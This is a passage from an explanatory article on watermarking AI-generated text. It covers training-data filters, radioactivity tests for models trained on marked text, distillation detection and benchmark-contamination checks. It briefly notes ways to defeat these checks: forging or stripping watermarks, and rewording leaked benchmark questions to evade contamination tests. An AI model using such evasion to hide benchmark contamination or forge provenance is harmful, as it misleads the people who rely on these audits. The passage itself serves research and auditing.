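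Kerner and colleagues watermark bits rather than tokens because converting a finished image back into tokens doesn't recover the originals exactly. When the image generator Infinity does this with one of its own images, it recovers only about 2.4 percent of the original tokens but 77 percent of the bits. Kerner and colleagues consider a false positive rate of up to about 1 percent acceptable for a very large training set. They list results for image quality, speed, resistance to removal and traces in models trained on marked images, but none for whether the filter improves the next model.

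A direct test for text would watermark the output of several models, edit some of it, mix it with human writing, run the filter and train new models on what was left. No such experiment appears to have been published. *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (2026) studies a related theoretical problem, repeatedly estimating probabilities from watermarked data. Simard's work with translations is still the nearest practical test, but it used a perfect filter on much older technology.

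### Date cut-offs and trusted sources

A developer can avoid the coverage problem by using only text archived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The archive date matters, rather than the publication date, because someone may have rewritten a 2019 page since then. If every document in the example corpus were newer than the cut-off, the developer would discard 600,000 human documents along with the 400,000 generated ones. The watermark filter removed only 600 human documents but missed more than half of the generated ones.

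Older text wasn't necessarily written by people either. The translation plug-ins that Venugopal and colleagues counted were already in use in 2011, so a corpus with a 2022 cut-off may still contain a good deal of machine translation, especially in languages with few websites.

Cut-offs and watermarks also both miss the text that ChatGPT and Claude wrote after the cut-off but before their makers began watermarking in 2026. Better watermarks won't help filter this text, because it was never marked.

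Choosing trusted sources works for text of any age. Google did this after it gave up on fingerprinting translations. "If you look good, we'll keep your examples," Norvig said, according to The Register, and Google threw out examples from sites that looked "sketchy".

Choosing sources can work about as well as filtering with a fairly good watermark. Visokay and colleagues estimate that keeping only the best-connected sites would cut the share of pages with text generated or edited by a language model from 24 to 12 percent. A watermark filter would cut it to 14 percent without excluding smaller sites, if 60 percent of those pages carried a watermark and the filter detected 80 percent of the marked pages.

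The two methods can also work together. If a combined test of all the short reviews on a site shows that many carry Gemini's watermark, the site's owner may well be using other models too. The developer could then give the whole site less weight, which would reduce the influence of some text that has no readable watermark.

### What escapes and what gets lost

A watermark filter misses some kinds of generated text more often than others. It tends to miss the output of older models and of open models that people run themselves, along with short posts, code, translations, heavily edited pages, and pages whose publishers removed the watermark because they feared a lower search ranking. It works best on long, unedited answers from the newest commercial models, which may be better training material than much of what it misses. Filtering could therefore lower the average quality of the generated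 text left in the corpus, even as it reduces that text's share of the corpus.

False alarms make up a small part of the human writing that the filter removes. If a quarter of the 192,000 marked documents it removes are human articles that a model translated or thoroughly polished, that would be 48,000 documents, eighty times as many as the false alarms. The filter would remove a larger share of the work of people who use a model to write in a second language, and a larger share of the text in languages where much of what is available is translated. For those languages, labeling the flagged documents is probably better than deleting them.

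Some people might want a filter to discard their text. A publisher that objects to AI companies training on its articles could have a chatbot rephrase them, which would add a genuine watermark. Someone could also forge a watermark to try to get another site's pages excluded. Kerner and colleagues consider a similar danger for images, where an attacker might try to stop a developer from using large collections of natural pictures. If the watermarked share of a large site suddenly jumps, the developer should compare the pages with older archived copies before dropping them.

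## What happens when watermarked text is trained on anyway?

Even a good filter misses some watermarked text, and many developers won't test for watermarks at all. A model trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the tokens that the watermark's key favored. Researchers call this preference "radioactivity", and someone who has the key can test the model for it.

### How the test works

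Suppose a green-list watermark hashes the two preceding tokens, and after "weather was" the token "grey" is green and "overcast" is red. The marked model then writes "grey" much more often than it otherwise would. A second model trained on enough of this text learns that "grey" is the usual continuation. The hash gives each pair of tokens its own green list, so learning which tokens are preferred after one pair doesn't help the second model predict which are preferred after another. The trace in the second model therefore consists of many small preferences, each tied to a sequence in the training text.

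Most of the model's ordinary output contains other sequences, so running the usual detector on it works badly. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, designed a test that looks where the habits are likely to be. With open access, meaning that the tester has the suspect model's weights, it works as follows:

1. The tester takes text that carries the watermark and feeds it into the suspect model.
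2. At each position, the tester records the token that the model considers most likely to come next.
3. The key and the preceding tokens of the text show whether that predicted token is green.
4. The tester compares the number of green predictions with the share γ expected by chance.

The test can detect a tiny preference for green tokens because it can cover so many predictions. With γ = 0.25 and 225,000 predictions, as in the study, a model that never saw marked text should pick about 56,250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 205. The probability that such a model would pick at least 57,130 (25.4 percent) by chance, called the p-value, is 10⁻⁵.

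With closed access, the tester can only send the model questions and score its answers. To reduce noise, the tester counts only tokens that follow sequences known to occur in the watermarked text. In one comparison on 75,000 tokens, this lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹².

### Why repeated phrases have to be removed

Suppose a marked text contains "The weather is nice" twice, and "nice" is green after "weather is". When the suspect model reaches the second "The weather is", it will probably predict "nice" because the phrase appeared earlier in the text. The prediction counts as green, although the model didn't learn it from marked training data. Marked text contains many green tokens, so such copying raises the green count.

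The test therefore skips a position if its preceding tokens have already appeared in the text or the question. It also counts each combination of preceding tokens and predicted token only once, as an ordinary watermark detector does.

Sander and colleagues tested these rules on a model that had not trained on marked text, for which the p-value should average about 0.5. It averaged 0.46 with open access and 0.42 with closed access. When they counted each combination once but didn't exclude copying, the average fell to 0.053 with open access and below 10⁻³⁰ with closed access. A tester who made this mistake with closed access would have had seemingly overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on marked text, even though it had not.

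Some watermarks cause false alarms even without repeats. WaterMax generates several versions of a passage without steering the choice of tokens, then keeps the version with the most green tokens. This favors phrasings in which the natural next word is green, and a model that never trained on the marked text also predicts natural next words. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, got a p-value of one in a million for WaterMax in a case where the ordinary green list gave 0.93. A sensible check for such false alarms is to run the same test on a model released before the marked text existed.

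### How much marked text leaves a trace?

In the 2024 experiment, Llama-2-chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in all. It wrote one set with a green-list watermark and another without. The researchers mixed the two sets in different proportions and fine-tuned an older Llama model of the same size on each mixture. The table shows the marked share at which they could detect the trace:

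| Access to the suspect model | Tester has the marked text used in training | Tester has only similar marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Open | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Closed | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

A company rarely knows which of its model's answers someone else collected, so having only similar text is the more realistic case. Without a watermark, the researchers could detect training on generated text only if they had the suspect model's weights and much of the actual training text.

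The 5 percent figure applies to a fairly strong watermark and a model that went through the data three times, so it is not a general threshold. The trace is clearer when a model fits its training text more closely. In a separate test with only watermarked training data, raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Lighter fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights gave a p-value of 10⁻¹¹.

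The tester also has to guess which kind of output to test. After the model was trained on watermarked English text, its English output gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, but its output in the other languages tested gave p-values from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻².

A developer checking its own new model for its own watermark is in the best position, because it has the weights and the key and can generate as much marked text as it needs. Processing a million tokens took Sander and colleagues about two hours on one graphics processor. The developer could also test a small trial model before paying to train a large one. A positive result would show that marked text got past the filter, but not which documents or how many.

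### Catching a model that learned from another

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, usually to give a cheaper model some of a stronger one's abilities. In their work on TextSeal, published in May 2026, Sander and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive distillation. A teacher with 14 billion parameters wrote solutions to math problems, and a student with 3 billion trained on roughly 2,000 to 2,400 of these solutions for each watermark.

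Gumbel-max sampling, SynthID-Text and TextSeal all left clear traces in the student models trained on watermarked text. For TextSeal, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁴, or 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to high-entropy positions. With equal amounts of training data, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace. These schemes preserve the teacher's probabilities on average across keys, but the student learns the pattern of the one key used in its training text. The watermarks did no obvious harm to the students. Their scores on school math problems rose from 64.5 percent to between 75 and 80 percent, a gain similar to or larger than the gain from unmarked solutions.

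The test conditions strongly favored detection. Every solution was watermarked, and the testers had the student's weights and tested it on the same solutions it had trained on. A company that suspects a competitor of training on its model's output may have none of these advantages.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results when students were tested on new text similar to their training data. The green list often left a strong trace only when it made the teacher's answers considerably worse. The paper's alternative uses a small third model to estimate which tokens a student is likely to learn, and favors green tokens mainly where they are already plausible under that model. At the same teacher accuracy on math problems, the alternative's p-value was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the green list. Neither value would justify an accusation,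 although the formula used to calculate them is deliberately cautious. Both traces faded as the marked share of the training data fell.

Even a very low p-value doesn't prove distillation. Claude's and Gemini's watermarked answers are now on public web pages, so a competitor's model could pick up a trace of the watermark from training on an ordinary web crawl. The test also can't detect training on answers generated before a company began watermarking. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) says that such methods require watermarking the teacher model in advance, which may affect its performance.

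### Can the trained model emit the mark?

The trace in a model may be strong enough to appear in what it writes. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B on 640,000 marked passages, about 164 million tokens, that the same model had written. They then had the trained model write texts of 200 tokens with no watermarking software. The AUC, as before, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation from human text:

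| Watermark | Preceding tokens hashed | Median p-value, original marked text | Median p-value, trained model's text | AUC, trained model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | None | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.98 |
| Gumbel-max | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 | 0.88 |
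| Gumbel-max | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 | 0.65 |

If the hash uses no preceding tokens, the green list never changes, and the model only has to learn one list of favored tokens. With one preceding token and a vocabulary of 50,000, it has to learn up to 50,000 lists. With two, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and most of them appear rarely or never in the training text. A designer who uses fewer preceding tokens to help the watermark survive editing therefore makes it easier for other models to learn.

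SynthID-Text hashes four preceding tokens, which should make accidental copying of Google's and Anthropic's marks difficult. As a rough guide, if scores follow bell curves, a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would flag about 4 percent of 200-token texts from the model in the last row of the table. It would flag about a quarter of that model's 2,000-token texts if the signal keeps growing with length.

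That model trained only on marked text. In a web corpus, the marked share is much smaller, though the total amount may be much larger, and more training strengthens the mark. In a variant where the student learned directly from the teacher's probabilities, training five times as long lowered the median p-value for the two-token green list from 0.1 to 0.012. In image generators, the mark can carry over almost completely. In *BitMark* (2025), Kerner and colleagues fine-tuned a second image generator of the same design on marked images, and the detector then found the mark in 99.7 percent of the generator's output at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

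There is strong evidence that a model can learn to emit a watermark, but only when it trains mostly or entirely on marked output and the pattern is easy to learn. The evidence that chatbots trained on ordinary web data will do so is weak. None of these experiments tested a commercial chatbot, and the 2024 study found the trace hardly detectable in plain output.

If another model is trained on Claude's watermarked text, a match with Claude's key could come from that model instead of Claude. Gu and colleagues advise against using watermarks to blame a particular model, because a forger could train another one to emit the mark on purpose. A mark picked up by accident would mislead an accuser in the same way.

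Inherited watermarks are less of a problem for training filters. Text from a model that inherited a mark is still generated text, so a developer who wants to exclude all generated text would catch slightly more of it. The filter removes the wrong text only if the developer treats sources differently, for example by excluding its own model's output but keeping a competitor's. Surveys that estimate a single company's share of text would come out slightly too high. Suppose 5 percent of pages come from that company's model, and the detector finds 80 percent of them. If another 20 percent of pages come from a model that inherited the mark, and the detector flags 4 percent of those instead of the usual 1 percent, an estimate corrected for the detector's usual error rates rises from 5 to 5.8 percent.

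### Checking for leaked tests and copied documents

Radioactivity can also show whether a model has trained on a particular set of documents, such as a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions that developers use to compare models. If the questions leak into the training data, a model's score partly reflects memorization.

In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had a model reword benchmark questions with a strong green-list watermark. One reworded question was "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73 percent of the tokens were green instead of 50 percent. Existing models scored about the same on most of the reworded questions as on the originals.

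The researchers then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens and deliberately slipped in batches of the marked questions. They fed the questions back into the finished models and tested the predictions. The table gives the p-value and, in brackets, the gain in accuracy in percentage points:

| Batches containing the questions | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 questions from MMLU |
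|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | Below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | Below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | Below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | Below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test worked best on the MMLU questions, which contain the most text. It could miss a small advantage on a short benchmark, but in these runs it clearly detected every gain of about 10 points. Smaller models gained less from the same number of batches and showed weaker traces, so larger unfair advantages generally came with lower p-values.

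Hashing more tokens helped detection here, contrary to the pattern in Gu and colleagues' results. A benchmark is short and the test counts each combination of tokens only once, so a longer hash leaves more combinations to count. With 16 batches of the ARC-Easy questions, hashing two preceding tokens instead of none raised the number of scored predictions from 5,000 to 47,000 and lowered the p-value from about 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻³⁹.

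The test may miss a weaker watermark. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a competing test, reports p-values of 0.61 and 0.13 for the method with four repetitions of the questions and δ = 2 instead of 4. A developer who wants to cheat can also reword the questions again or train only on the answers. If the suspect model has a different tokenizer, the tester can score only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, which weakens the test.

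Publishers could audit the use of their articles in the same way, by having a model reword each one with a watermark before publication. Fernandez and colleagues found that this marks books and encyclopedia articles well but often fails on code, where rewording can break the program. They also describe work on detecting whether a chatbot looked up marked documents while answering, even if it never trained on them. The drawback is that a model would rewrite everything the publisher prints, and a training filter with the right key would treat it all as generated.

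### Larger corpora, several marks and further training

In the benchmark experiment, which trained a model from scratch, the MMLU questions left a clear trace even though the four batches made up only 0.04 percent of the training text. A developer might not be able to detect every watermark that makes up the same share of a web corpus, because the testers had the exact questions and the model was trained on them several times. Scattered web pages that appear only once in training should leave a fainter trace, and a corpus of trillions of tokens is hundreds of times larger than the one in the experiment.

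The three benchmarks in each run were watermarked with different keys, and the researchers could test for each one separately. Different keys produce unrelated green lists, so one watermark shouldn't be mistaken for another. But the benchmarks were separate sets of questions, while on the web several companies' models write about the same subjects and use the same phrases, so their keys will sometimes favor different next words.

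Unmarked text from the same model can also weaken the trace. In the 2024 study, two otherwise similar runs used fine-tuning data that was 10 percent marked. The p-value was about 10⁻³² when people had written the other 90 percent and 10⁻¹⁵ when a model had. Sander and colleagues suspect that the human text shared fewer word sequences with the marked text. If so, ChatGPT's unmarked answers from outside Europe would partly mask the trace of its marked ones, because they contain many of the same sequences without the watermark's bias.

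Further training weakens a trace without necessarily removing it. After a second round of fine-tuning on human-written conversations, the open-access p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still clear evidence. Gu and colleagues' models, however, stopped emitting a detectable watermark after further fine-tuning on ordinary web text. The two experiments used different models and data, but their results are compatible because a preference has to be strong to show up in a 200-token answer, while a test of 225,000 predictions can detect one of less than half a percentage point.
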